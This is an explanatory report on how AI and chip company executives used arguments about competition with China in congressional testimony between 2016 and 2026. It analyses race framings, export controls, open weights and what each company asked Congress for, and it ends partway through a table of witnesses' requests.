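# How AI companies invoke national competition when they testify to Congress

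## What is meant by an AI race and by non-rivalrous development?

Since 2016, American companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and companies that make the chips it runs on, have sent executives to testify before the US Congress. Many of these witnesses have made the race argument, which holds that the United States is competing with other countries, above all China, and that Congress should adopt a particular policy because it would keep America ahead. Some of the same companies have also said that advanced AI ought to benefit everyone, and that building it safely may require rival countries to work together. Whether these two positions conflict depends on what the race is over and whether one country's progress has to be another's loss.

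### How a congressional hearing works

Congress does much of its detailed work in committees, each with its own subjects, such as commerce or banking. A member of the majority party chairs the committee, and the senior member from the other party is the ranking member. At a hearing, the committee takes evidence from invited witnesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the U.S. Senate*, a 2010 guide by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, explains that the chair generally controls the schedule and that a Senate committee must normally announce a hearing's subject a week ahead. Some committees try to hear every reasonable point of view, and others invite only witnesses who hold a particular view. Minority members have a right to call their own witnesses on at least one day. The guide also mentions publicity and political messages among the reasons for holding a hearing.

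The committee chair has usually framed the question before any company speaks. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, titled a hearing on 8 May 2025 "Winning the AI Race". In the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), he said the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". All four witnesses came from industry: Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD; Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power; and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Witnesses who talk about a race at a hearing with that title are partly responding to the chair's framing.

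Witnesses can also decline to testify, at least at first. In June 2026 Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's ranking member, invited Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, to a public hearing, where he would have five minutes for oral testimony and then take questions (Warren, 2026). Huang declined (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify*, 2026). In November the committee asked again and threatened a subpoena, a legal order to appear (Pringle, *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify*, 2026). The committee's official notice for the 3 December hearing, *Protecting America’s AI Advantage*, lists Huang as the only witness.

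Congressional testimony is both written and spoken. Senate witnesses must generally file a written statement at least a day in advance, and committees seldom limit its length, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). The witness then gives a short spoken summary and takes questions from the members, who on several committees have five minutes each. Senators often send further questions in writing after the hearing. Altman appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, and his written answers, *Questions for the Record* (2023), are dated 22 June. Such answers fill at least 36 pages of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the printed record of the Cruz hearing. Company staff have time to polish the written parts, so the spoken answers are probably the better guide to what an executive says under pressure.

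House practice is similar. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) describes an additional "truth in testimony" rule, which requires private witnesses to disclose recent federal grants and contracts so that members can consider them.

The legal duty to be truthful is narrower than many people assume. Most committees rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings about legislation, though they do so more often in investigations. A photograph in Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) shows Huang taking the oath on 3 December. A sworn witness commits perjury by deliberately lying about something material, but not by giving an answer that is misleading yet literally true. An unsworn witness can commit a crime under the general false-statements law, which carries up to five years in prison. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements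 and Perjury* (2024), the statement must be false, the speaker must know it is false and intend to deceive, and the falsehood must be capable of influencing the body that hears it. Within Congress, the law covers administrative matters and committee "investigations and reviews", which fits an oversight hearing more clearly than a general discussion of policy.

These rules matter most for checkable facts, such as whether a company knew where its chips were going. A warning that America will lose its lead unless Congress acts is a forecast, and a prosecutor would probably struggle to prove that a witness knew it was false.

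### Three races

At the December 2026 hearing, the witness, Jensen Huang, and the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, both spoke of winning, but they seem to have meant different things. Huang wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "America must win the global AI competition", and gave as a first principle that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. Scott had opened the session by saying that the race "is not simply about market share", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). He spoke of sovereignty and of dominance "for generations to come".

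The frontier race is the competition to build the most capable AI systems first. People usually place the finish line at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work, or at superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Companies define AGI differently, so they could disagree about who had won. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Altman and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, both link a more democratic world to democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do.

 

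Being first matters most if it brings a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* points out that the race metaphor suggests a finish line, a loser and a decisive edge for the winner. It quotes the China analyst Dan Wang, who doubts that the winner would have such an edge because Chinese laboratories are close enough behind to follow soon after an American breakthrough. Wang therefore prefers to talk about winning "the AI future". The Council on Foreign Relations asks how anyone would know that AGI had arrived. If the two countries reached it six months apart, it would also be unclear what the leader could do in that time to change its position permanently.

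The diffusion race is the competition to have the most people and countries use one's own chips, models and standards. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, said America is winning if 80 percent of the world uses American technology and losing if 80 percent uses Chinese technology. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, quote him when describing one of five separate races between the two countries. This race has no set end because customers can switch to the other country's technology.

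It is also hard to measure. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that surveys of AI adoption contradict one another. In one from July 2024, 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones, but other criteria give different results. The result can also differ between layers of the technology. If a company in Kenya runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips, America has won the customer for hardware but lost it for software.

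In military competition, countries try to turn AI into an advantage in war and intelligence. The winner could deter or defeat a rival because it had better AI-supported weapons, analysis and decisions. A country can lead the frontier race and still do badly in military competition. Kahl and Mitre argue that slow procurement and resistance to change hold back American security agencies, which do not get early access to the newest models.

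Some people think the winner of the frontier race would also win the military one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects those with superintelligence to have "complete dominance over those who don't". The paper argues that this would happen only if superintelligence brought an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. A gradual improvement would give rivals time to respond, and a rival might also use force or coercion to stop the project before it succeeded.

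### Rival and excludable goods

Economists call a good rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others. An advanced chip is rival because once Nvidia sells it to one buyer, it can't sell that chip to another. The manufacturer can produce more, but that takes time. Compute, the processing power that chips supply for training and running AI, is also rival, because an hour of a chip's full capacity spent on one job is not available for another. Huang's second principle in December 2026, that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country, only makes sense for a rival good.

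A published algorithm is non-rival, meaning that every laboratory can use it at the same time without leaving less of it for the others. One example is quantization, a technique for storing a model's numbers less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes how the Chinese company Alibaba uses it to halve the memory its models need.

A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, which is a separate property from being rival. A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters or weights, which are non-rival because copying them leaves the original intact. The developer decides whether they are excludable. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access, while anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Brookings finds that most top American models are closed and most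 leading Chinese ones are open.

| Good | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip | Yes | Yes, the seller can refuse a buyer |
| Weights of a closed model | No | Yes, while the developer keeps them secret |
| Weights of an open-weight model | No | Hardly, once they are public |
| Published algorithm | No | Hardly, patents aside |

Withholding a model's weights does not always prevent others from acquiring its abilities. In distillation, a developer without access to those weights trains another model on the first model's outputs, and the new model gains some of the same abilities. Anthropic has reported large-scale distillation of its models by three Chinese laboratories. Even when a model's weights are free, running it still requires scarce hardware.

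This helps explain why so much policy concerns chips. Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods and technology abroad or require a license for it. A government can apply them more easily to a physical object than to a published idea. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. Its officials have to watch for diversion, the onward movement of controlled goods to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have them. Outbound investment rules limit what US persons may invest in certain foreign technology companies. Compute complicates both kinds of rule, because a developer can rent it from another country without moving a chip. Scott complained in December 2026 of reports that Chinese developers were renting American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

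### Absolute and relative gains

AI development is non-rivalrous, as the term is used here, if one country can make progress without making another worse off. This is possible with non-rival goods, which one country can use without leaving less for others. If a laboratory in one country publishes a better method for designing medicines, patients in other countries can benefit too. But governments may also care about their position relative to a rival, and may then not welcome a good that everyone can share.

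A country's absolute gain is its improvement over its own earlier position. Its relative gain is that improvement minus its rival's. Suppose two countries score 100 and 80 on a hypothetical index of AI capability, and a new technique then helps both.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capability before | 100 | 80 |
| Capability after | 130 | 120 |
| Absolute gain | +30 | +40 |
| Relative gain | −10 | +10 |

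Both countries have gained in absolute terms, but A has lost ground in relative terms because its lead has shrunk from 20 points to 10. Relative gains between two countries always add up to zero, however much both improve.

Real governments presumably care about both. A simple way to combine them is to write a country's overall benefit as *U = V − k(W − V)*, where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its rival's, and *k* is how much it minds falling behind. A's overall benefit is 30 − 10*k*, so it welcomes the new technique if *k* is below 3 and would rather block it if *k* is above 3. B's is 40 + 10*k*, so it welcomes the technique whatever its value of *k*.

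Much of the disagreement about AI races is in effect about how large *k* is. It should be low for weather forecasting, high for weapons, and very high if a small lead at the frontier could bring a decisive strategic advantage, because the loser's absolute gains might then be worth little. Fear of falling behind can also lead to a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to make itself safer makes another feel less safe and respond in kind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of an "intense security dilemma and arms race" over superintelligence. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) found that critics think talk of an AI cold war can itself encourage militarisation and make cooperation harder.

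The diffusion race looks zero-sum because Sacks scored it by market share. Shares always add up to 100 percent, so one country's share can rise only if another's falls, but the number of people using each country's technology can grow at the same time.

Relative scores also don't show harm to both sides. If an accident lowered both A's and B's scores by 50 points, A's lead would not change. Kahl and Mitre call one of their five races a "race to the bottom", in which competitors cut corners on safety and make misuse, accidental escalation or loss of control more likely.

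## What did AI developers tell Congress about other countries from 2016 to 2024?

### The first hearing, in 2016

Ted Cruz, who titled his 2025 hearing "Winning the AI Race", chaired the first congressional hearing devoted to AI, "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", before a Senate Commerce subcommittee on 30 November 2016. *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, gives his opening remarks in full. He called the United States "the preeminent leader" in AI and warned that "that could soon change", citing a newspaper report that China's internet companies wanted to compete head-to-head with American ones. He said that ceding leadership to China, Russia or other governments would put America at a technological disadvantage and could affect national security. He wanted members to begin learning about the subject but did not say what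 Congress should do.

One of the witnesses was Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a nonprofit. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he wrote that America had "a lead, but hardly a monopoly". He listed other countries' progress: Chinese teams had won the top categories of an image recognition contest that year, South Korea had declared a billion-dollar AI fund, and Canada had produced some of the technology behind the boom and was investing more. Since Canada is an American ally, this was a list of economic competitors rather than enemies.

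Brockman's advice was to "compete on applications, but cooperate on open, basic research". He said companies already did this by publishing their basic techniques and keeping the details of their products to themselves. Google's subsidiary DeepMind, for example, published the methods it had used to play Atari video games, but not its work using such techniques to make Google's data centres more efficient. Publishing let laboratories build on one another's results and attracted scientists who cared more about advancing the field than about money.

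Brockman argued that the United States could share its research and still keep its lead, as long as the best people kept coming and inventors kept their head start. The Chinese company Baidu could use a published algorithm as easily as Google could, but he said the inventor of a technique is usually the first to deploy it, because it already has the expertise and infrastructure. He also said openness had drawn the world's researchers to the United States, where even Baidu had opened laboratories. This was an advantage because researchers, unlike algorithms, can only work in one place at a time. Brockman gave examples of both advantages but no measure of how large or lasting either was.

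Most of his requests would have required federal spending. He asked Congress to maintain or increase funding for basic AI research, and said unclassified federal spending on it was about $1.1 billion in 2015. He cited evidence that society would benefit most if spending on basic research were two to four times the actual level, although that estimate covered basic research in general, not AI specifically. He also suggested higher salaries for academics on federal grants, to increase the supply of trained people.

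Brockman's other requests had less to do with foreign countries. He wanted the government to run public contests, modeled on the self-driving car races that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2004. The best car in the first race covered seven miles of a 150-mile desert course, and three years later six of eleven teams finished a harder urban course. He also wanted the government to track progress in AI and to coordinate with industry on safety, security and ethics.

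Witnesses at the 2016 Senate hearing used foreign competition as a reason to spend more on AI. Brockman told the senators that basic research was happening in industry, "but we cannot do too much of it", as Route Fifty (2016) reported. Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) took the panel's message to be that China, India and other nations would overtake American research unless the country educated far more experts. That is a little stronger than Brockman's own statement, which does not mention India and spends more time on how openness had helped America than on who might catch up. But he ended by arguing that the most powerful economy would eventually have to be the most AI-driven one, so the United States had to lead in developing and applying the technology.

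### Facebook and the Chinese competitors

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook, used Chinese competition to warn the Senate against overly restrictive rules. He was testifying after news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator who had mentioned the dangers of excessive regulation, asked which kinds of rules would not help. Zuckerberg gave face recognition as an example. VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems* quotes him as saying that companies should obtain special consent for it, but that American firms must still be able to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

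Zuckerberg gave this brief answer at a hearing about privacy, and he was not opposing all regulation. He accepted consent, and told senators that Facebook was already extending the controls required by the European Union's new privacy law, including consent for face recognition, to users around the world. He said it would do so "regardless of what the regulatory outcome is" in America, according to CNN (2018). If Facebook was going to ask for consent anyway, a law requiring it could hardly have put the company further behind China. The warning makes sense only if it was about stricter rules, such as a ban or tight limits on developing the technology, and he did not say which rules he meant.

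Still, later witnesses would make arguments of the same form. Chinese companies face fewer restrictions, the reasoning goes, so restricting American companies helps China, which is a reason not to regulate. That conclusion depends on whether America should want to win at the restricted activity, which Zuckerberg did not discuss.

### OpenAI in 2018

Eight days after Zuckerberg first appeared before the Senate, Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, testified to a House subcommittee on information technology. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) supports American leadership in AI but does not name any rival country. Clark wanted the United States to lead partly so that it could coordinate the global response to AI, and he hoped its leadership would benefit the entire world as well as American citizens.

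The threat to that lead was mostly domestic. Companies were hiring academics away from universities, and universities could not keep up with demand from students. The University of California at Berkeley received 474 applications for AI doctorates in 2011 and admitted 13 people. By 2018 it had 2,229 applications and admitted 46. Clark wrote that without aggressive investment America risked "squandering its opportunity to lead". He asked for retraining programmes for workers and more funded doctoral places, including places for students from abroad. In this statement, he wrote about foreigners mainly as people America should want to educate.

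Clark also asked for ethical norms, which researchers, companies and officials would develop together. These could later become templates for law, and might spare Congress from regulating in a hurry. He wanted to start with norms because AI was software that spread widely, ran on standard hardware and had developers all over the world, so "traditional control regimes and other policy tools don't seem to apply". Five years later, some developers asked for controls on the hardware he had described as standard. The largest training runs by then depended on huge numbers of specialised chips, so the two positions may be consistent.

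His third request was that the government measure AI. He suggested giving one agency the main responsibility for this, and floated reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 to 1995. Clark was sometimes more dramatic in his spoken answers. MeriTalk reports that, when members asked whether existing regulation was enough, he called it "a question of existential importance to basically the world", describing the stakes as global rather than national.

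His statement included the OpenAI Charter, which the company had just published, as an attachment. In it, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a competitive race without time for safety precautions. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The Charter does not require the other project to be American. But OpenAI would judge whether a project qualified, and if it distrusted the Chinese government, it could presumably decide that no Chinese project ever would.

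Brockman returned to Congress on 26 June 2018 to appear before two House Science subcommittees, where members were already talking about a race. In the printed record, *Artificial Intelligence* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2018), the committee's Republican chair, Lamar Smith, cited one account that China was investing $7 billion in AI through 2030. He also quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world. Randy Weber, a subcommittee chair, said that big investments by China and Europe already threatened American dominance.

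Brockman took nearly the opposite approach in his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, and named no rival. He warned that a military arms race toward AGI was possible and would itself be dangerous, because the pressure to deploy first would discourage developers from checking that a system was safe. He argued that "any society which successfully builds safe AGI will win collectively", so projects with compatible values should see themselves as being in friendly competition. His argument assumes the gains would be so large that it should matter little who gains more. That is easier to accept if everyone shares in the benefits. Brockman said they should, but he also listed as an open question whether people in countries without powerful AGI would remain meaningful actors. A government that took that question seriously would have a good reason to want AGI first.

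Brockman asked the government to measure how quickly AI was advancing. OpenAI had found that the computing power behind the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months for six years, a 300,000-fold increase, and he thought this made it unwise to rule out AGI arriving sooner than most people expected. He also asked for the foundations of international coordination, because he thought a more adversarial climate made a good outcome less likely. He proposed starting with measurement here too, since each government's measuring team would want to talk to its foreign counterparts to agree on common methods and standards.

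During questioning, Weber, who was out of time, asked for a yes or no on whether losing dominance in AI would put America "in a really bad spot in worldwide competitiveness". Brockman said "Yes", and so did the other two witnesses. It would be unfair to read much into these answers, because Weber supplied the whole claim and a one-word answer left no room for the qualifications in the written statement. But the exchange shows how a company can end up on the record supporting the race argument when its own statement warns against racing.

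When Debbie Lesko, a Republican, asked Brockman which countries were the major players, he placed the United States "possibly top of the list" and said that China and many European countries were investing heavily. In the same answer he discussed coordinating with other countries on safety and ethics. He added that America most needed talent to keep its lead, and that OpenAI's staff came from many countries. When Lesko asked about espionage, he said that researchers in the field normally published their work, and that companies were only beginning to discuss which results were too powerful to share. In 2016 he had told the Senate that industry laboratories published everything they discovered.

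Brockman also said Congress did not need to create a new agency, because existing ones could do the measuring and run competitions. In 2018, OpenAI cited foreign competition as a reason to spend on research and talent, and an arms race as a reason to cooperate. It did not ask for binding rules on its own models.

### Values and standards in 2019

Clark, by then OpenAI's policy director, testified twice in June 2019. On 13 June he spoke to the House Intelligence Committee about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019) hardly mentioned other countries, though an intelligence committee would have been a natural place to warn about foreign governments. One footnote said that suspicion of a government video had been connected to an attempted coup in Gabon, and another recommended Finland's free online AI course as an example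 of public education. Clark spoke of "bad actors", who could be anyone with a desktop computer and a good graphics card.

He asked for public education, more research on detecting fake media, and shared ways to measure how convincing it had become. He also described OpenAI's decision to release its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with a small version in February and a medium one in May. The company feared that people could use the full model to produce propaganda or impersonate others, though it said it was unsure how serious the threat was. The staged release was a retreat from the openness Brockman had praised in 2016, but OpenAI cited misuse in general as its reason and did not say that China might benefit.

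The second hearing was on 26 June before the House Science Committee. Clark's opening remarks dealt with systems that failed for people with darker skin or strong accents, and again mentioned no rival country. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2019) introduced OpenAI as a company building general-purpose AI to benefit all of humanity. In his spoken testimony, he asked for better testing tools, government benchmarks and funding for research that brought together computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists.

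The committee members, not the witnesses, raised China and foreign dominance. Brian Babin, a Republican, asked what it would mean if another country gained dominance in AI. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Clark replied that AI systems encode values and then apply them to whole populations, and that if America failed, "whichever society wins in AI" would partly determine the values people lived under. This was probably the strongest version of the race argument that OpenAI offered Congress in these years. It differs from Brockman's position a year earlier that any society that built safe AGI would win collectively. Clark tried to turn the argument toward domestic reform, saying that success would mean articulating values that the rest of the world thought were right. Babin summarized it more simply, saying that if America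 lost its primacy, more repressive countries could put their own values into effect.

Anthony Gonzalez, another Republican, then asked Clark whether he shared a concern about China setting AI standards globally. Clark agreed. He said a country that does not help write a standard is less able to see how it will change its economy or to prepare its industry for it. If America failed to invest in people who could do this work, there would be "lots of highly qualified reasonable people from China making those" standards instead. This concern is about the diffusion race, and Clark expresses it unusually calmly. He describes the Chinese experts as qualified and reasonable, and the problem he sees is that America might not send enough of its own. The policy that follows is to spend on expertise and take part in international standards bodies, which requires working directly with China.

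At the same hearing, a member of Congress used competition with China as a reason to go easy on companies, though no company had asked for this. Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, wanted Congress to make technology firms waive trade secrecy where it prevented outsiders from checking their systems. Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, doubted that this was practical "in light of our competition on the international scene with China". Whittaker answered that she meant access for independent auditors and researchers, not publication of everything. Her reply suggests the conflict between accountability and competition was smaller than McNerney supposed, since a company can show its system to an auditor without showing it to a competitor.

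When asked for an example of AI's potential, Clark chose health care, where he said countries could eventually combine their data to build better diagnostic systems.

### The hearings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year Congress was hearing from most of the leading developers. Millions of people now used their products, and senators wanted to know whether to regulate them.

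Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that the government should regulate AI. He proposed safety standards, independent audits, and a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses. This reversed the position OpenAI's Greg Brockman had taken before the House in 2018. Altman raised China only as a reason to regulate carefully, saying that rules that slowed American industry too much could let China or another country progress faster. He wanted the United States to regulate first and also suggested an international agency.

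On 25 July Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified before the same subcommittee and put more emphasis on foreign access to AI. He first recommended securing the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to chips and the trained models on companies' servers, to help America keep its lead and keep the technology from bad actors. He also asked for mandatory testing of powerful new models and for federal money to improve the tests. He put the most emphasis on the danger that AI might, within two or three years, help many more people carry out biological attacks. A small group with no connection to a rival state could carry out such an attack, so the case for testing would stand even if China had no AI industry. China mattered more to his case for protecting chips and models, which would require both restrictions and spending.

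A week earlier, on 18 July, Alexandr Wang had testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee about AI on the battlefield. Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares and labels data for AI developers and the US military. He made the race argument about China directly, saying that the Chinese military was spending between 1 and 2 percent of its budget on AI, while the Pentagon was spending between 0.1 and 0.2 percent.

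Comparing shares of military budgets makes the gap in AI spending look larger than it was. The American military budget was roughly three times the Chinese one on common estimates, so a tenfold difference in shares would mean about a threefold difference in money. Both shares are also hard to verify, because neither military labels all of its AI spending. Wang wanted the Pentagon to invest more in AI and to collect and organise the data it was wasting. He used China as a reason for this spending, some of which would go to the kind of service that Scale sold. He could still be right about the data, but Scale's commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from someone who wasn't selling such a service.

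William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, and Brad Smith of Microsoft testified together to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 12 September. Dally said that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development. He said developers abroad had alternatives to American chips, even if the American ones were currently better, and other nations would build AI with or without them. He concluded that safety rules would work only if many countries cooperated, and he favoured rules based on the risk of each use.

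Dally thus used foreign competition as a reason for America not to act alone. His premise matters a great deal for export controls, which do little if buyers can easily get equivalent chips elsewhere. It also suited Nvidia, which wanted to keep selling abroad. The premise is hard to reconcile with the testimony of Amodei, who had assumed seven weeks earlier that the supply chain could be secured. Both could be partly right if foreign chips existed but were too few or too weak to train the most capable models.

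Smith asked for more regulation, including "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid. He supported the framework that Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Democrat and Republican, had just published, which included licensing for high-risk AI. The framework also called for export controls against China and other adversaries, but Smith argued for licensing mainly as a way to keep AI under human control, with little reference to rival countries.

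A week later Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company, testified about open-weight models to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Mark Warner, the Democratic chair, had warned at the start that publishing the technical details of capable models, including their trained weights, was "a boost to foreign governments just as it is to startups". LeCun replied, in effect, that openness was how America would win. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records him saying that democracies should lead "ahead of our adversaries", so that the basic models would be developed in America and reflect its values. He also said open release would help the country develop its research "faster than our adversary".

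This does not fully answer Warner. Adversaries can download an open-weight model too, so openness gives America an advantage over them only if Americans make better use of it. LeCun's point that outside researchers and businesses could improve the models and build on them is a reason to think Americans might benefit. It is close to Brockman's 2016 argument, but Brockman was writing about published techniques. A rival that gets a technique still has to train its own model, while one that gets the weights already has a trained model.

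LeCun accepted a role for proprietary models and said that not every model could or should be open. He asked governments, "especially democracies", to agree on common standards, and welcomed work with regulators on transparency and safety testing. He therefore invoked the adversary mainly to argue against restricting open release, while supporting other kinds of rules. His opening statement did not name China. Jeffrey Ding, an academic at George Washington University, gave the panel's fullest account of Chinese AI. He thought China was much better at producing innovations than at spreading them through its economy, and counted 29 Chinese universities that met a basic standard for training AI engineers, against 159 in the United States.

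### What had changed by 2024

The most obvious change was in what the companies requested. In 2016 Brockman asked for research money, trained people and better measurement. By 2023 Altman, Amodei and Smith were asking Congress for binding rules on the most powerful or riskiest systems. Growing capabilities are probably a large part of the reason, since few systems in 2016 would have warranted a license. Licensing can also protect established companies from new competitors, which can less easily afford to comply, so the companies were not necessarily acting against their own interests by asking for rules.

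Developers also came to disagree about openness. In 2016 OpenAI described publication as normal across the industry and as a source of American strength. In its 2018 Charter, it wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and GPT-2 was an early test of holding a model back. By 2023 Meta was defending open release as a way to beat America's adversaries, while Anthropic wanted trained models kept secure for much the same purpose.

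Developers also came to describe other countries as more threatening. In 2016 Brockman counted Canada among the competitors. In 2023 Wang talked about the Chinese military and LeCun about adversaries. In September 2024, executives from Microsoft, Google and Meta testified at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on how Russia, Iran and China were trying to influence the American election, partly with AI. Defending against a propaganda campaign does not require being ahead in AI, and a company that is ahead can still miss fake accounts on its own platform.

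Throughout the period, witnesses generally assumed that America was ahead, but they seldom said how far ahead or how Congress would know if it lost the lead. Developers asked for better measurement in statements from 2016, 2018, 2019 and 2023, but they mostly wanted to measure AI progress in general rather than compare countries. They also continued to support international cooperation, although LeCun put democracies first, whereas Brockman in 2018 had hoped to bring companies and governments together.

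The witnesses cited competition with China in support of different policies, so a senator could agree with all of them that America should stay ahead and still not know how to vote on a bill. Wang used it to argue for more Pentagon spending, Zuckerberg used it to urge caution about privacy rules, and Altman cited it as one reason to design a licensing system carefully.

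## What did AI companies ask Congress for in 2025 and 2026 in order to win the race?

### DeepSeek's effect on the debate

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that was about as good at mathematics and programming as OpenAI's o1, then among the best models in the world. A week later DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Witnesses had generally taken the American lead for granted before 2025, but after R1 they had to explain how they would keep it.

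That May, Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told the Senate Commerce Committee that DeepSeek was "a starting gun in some ways for the broader population", because people now saw China as a real competitor and not a theoretical one. Jacky Rosen, a Democratic senator, introduced a bipartisan bill in February to ban DeepSeek from government devices, and another in May to extend the ban to federal contractors.

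The executives were calmer about the technology. When Ted Cruz asked the four witnesses in May how big a deal DeepSeek was, Sam Altman answered, "Not a huge deal." He said DeepSeek had made a good open model and an app that briefly overtook ChatGPT in downloads, and that he would worry only if the app looked likely to beat its American rivals for good. Brad Smith said Microsoft did not let its employees use the app, partly because data could go to China, but had been able to alter the open model to remove harmful effects.

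Smith and AMD's Lisa Su also thought that DeepSeek's limited resources had pushed it towards new methods. This could support an argument against export controls, which achieve less than their supporters hope if Chinese developers can do well without the best chips. It could also support an argument for the controls, because if those developers are already close, better chips might be all they need to catch up.

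### OpenAI's March 2025 submission

OpenAI made its most explicit use of DeepSeek in its submission of 13 March 2025 to the White House, which was collecting proposals for a national AI Action Plan. The company wrote that DeepSeek showed America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and it supported most of its requests with an argument about China. It wanted federal law to override state AI laws, arguing that the burden of complying with many of them would help Chinese competitors. It also wanted export policy to spread American AI among friendly countries and discourage them from using Chinese equipment.

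The boldest argument was about copyright. American developers defend training their models on books and journalism as fair use, a legal doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. OpenAI wrote that Chinese developers would have unrestricted access to such data regardless of American law, and that if American companies lost fair use, the race would be "effectively over".

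This overlooks that a developer without fair use can still buy a licence, so the question is partly how much the data would cost, not only whether Americans could have it. High licence fees might slow American developers, but OpenAI would have to show that the fees would be high enough to make the US lose the race. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, told Altman and Smith in May that he suspected developers simply wanted "to pay as little as possible" for other people's work.

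Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, quoted OpenAI's argument in a written question to Altman and asked whether he wanted America to treat intellectual property more like China does. Altman replied that existing American law, including fair use, had served both creators and technology companies well, and that the country should stand by it. His reply, which is in the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record, did not repeat the claim about China.

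### Energy and data in April

On 9 April, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, then chaired a think tank on technological competition, so he was not speaking for an AI developer. He asked for energy of every kind, quickly. He cited an estimate that data centres would need an additional 29 gigawatts of power by 2027 and 67 more by 2030. A typical nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. He also warned that if China reached superintelligence first, the balance of power would change in ways nobody could predict. This argument about the frontier race makes electricity a matter of national security.

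Wang, still chief executive of Scale AI, asked for a national reserve of data for AI development, wider use of AI by federal agencies, and one federal standard in place of differing state rules. In 2023 he had asked the Pentagon to spend more on AI and organise its data. Both times, he was partly asking the government to invest in what Scale sold.

### What the four witnesses requested in May

The Senate Commerce Committee announced that its hearing of 8 May would examine how removing regulatory barriers could help secure American dominance. Cruz opened by presenting a choice between American entrepreneurship and Europe's "command and control policies". He promised a bill to create a regulatory sandbox, which would let companies try out AI under relaxed rules.

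Democrats also accepted that the United States was in a race. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*, ranking member Maria Cantwell urged the government to move fast and set standards so that American technology would spread. But she wanted more public money for science, and she criticised President Trump's tariffs for turning potential allies into enemies. She proposed a "tech NATO" of five advanced democracies that would tell other countries whose technology was safe to buy.

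The table combines the witnesses' written statements, their spoken answers and their replies to later questions.

| | Altman (OpenAI) | Su (AMD) | Intrator (CoreWeave) | Smith (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and permits | Much more generation; faster permits | Rapid building of data centres with reliable, clean power | More power at low cost; predictable, shorter reviews | A lead agency and firm timelines for federal permits; a modern grid |
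| Chips | Make chips, network gear and server racks in America | More domestic manufacturing and packaging; tax incentives for chip design | Reliable access to global suppliers | No separate request |
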